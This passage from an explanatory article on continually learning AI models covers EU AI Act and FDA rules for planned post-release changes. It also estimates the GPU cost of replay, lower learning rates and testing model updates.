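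### Rules for systems that keep learning

The law is another reason for caution in some fields. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But under Article 43, a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

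Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats medical AI similarly, allowing a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan for approval along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance, from December 2024, covers updates that software makes automatically as well as those that engineers release.

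Both systems therefore allow learning after release, as long as the provider can say in advance what will change. This is practical for a heart monitor that adjusts its thresholds within set limits, but much harder for a language model that might learn anything from any of its users.

These rules can't explain why most frozen models are kept fixed. Neither generally applies to ordinary chatbots, and developers were already freezing their models before either rule existed.

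### How better hardware could still help

Hardware still matters, because most of the remedies use extra computation. If the example GPU uses replay to rehearse 1,000 old tokens while learning from 1,000 new ones, the update takes 126 milliseconds instead of 78. Comparing the model's predictions on the old tokens with those of the original model adds about 16 milliseconds. Together, these steps roughly double the time learning takes, which is noticeable in a large service but not prohibitive.

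Faster updates would also make lower learning rates more practical. Marek and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but needed proportionally more updates, so a tenfold cut takes about ten times as long. With 1,000-token updates, removing the delay from Adam's memory traffic would save 30 of the 78 milliseconds each update takes. That would help, but replay allowed the same researchers to use a high learning rate without much forgetting, so improving the training method could save more time than improving the chip.

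Testing an update takes far more computation than making it. If each of the 30,000 tests produces a 1,000-token answer, the tests take the example GPU at least eight minutes of arithmetic, about 6,000 times as long as the 78-millisecond update. A service that updated a million private models once a day would need about one GPU for the updates and more than 5,500 for the tests.

Faster processors would reduce that number. Putting memory next to the processor would help less, because a GPU can process hundreds of test questions for the same model in one batch. Better chips also wouldn't supply the tests, and for many of the tasks people give language models, nobody has yet written a test that reliably distinguishes good updates from bad ones.
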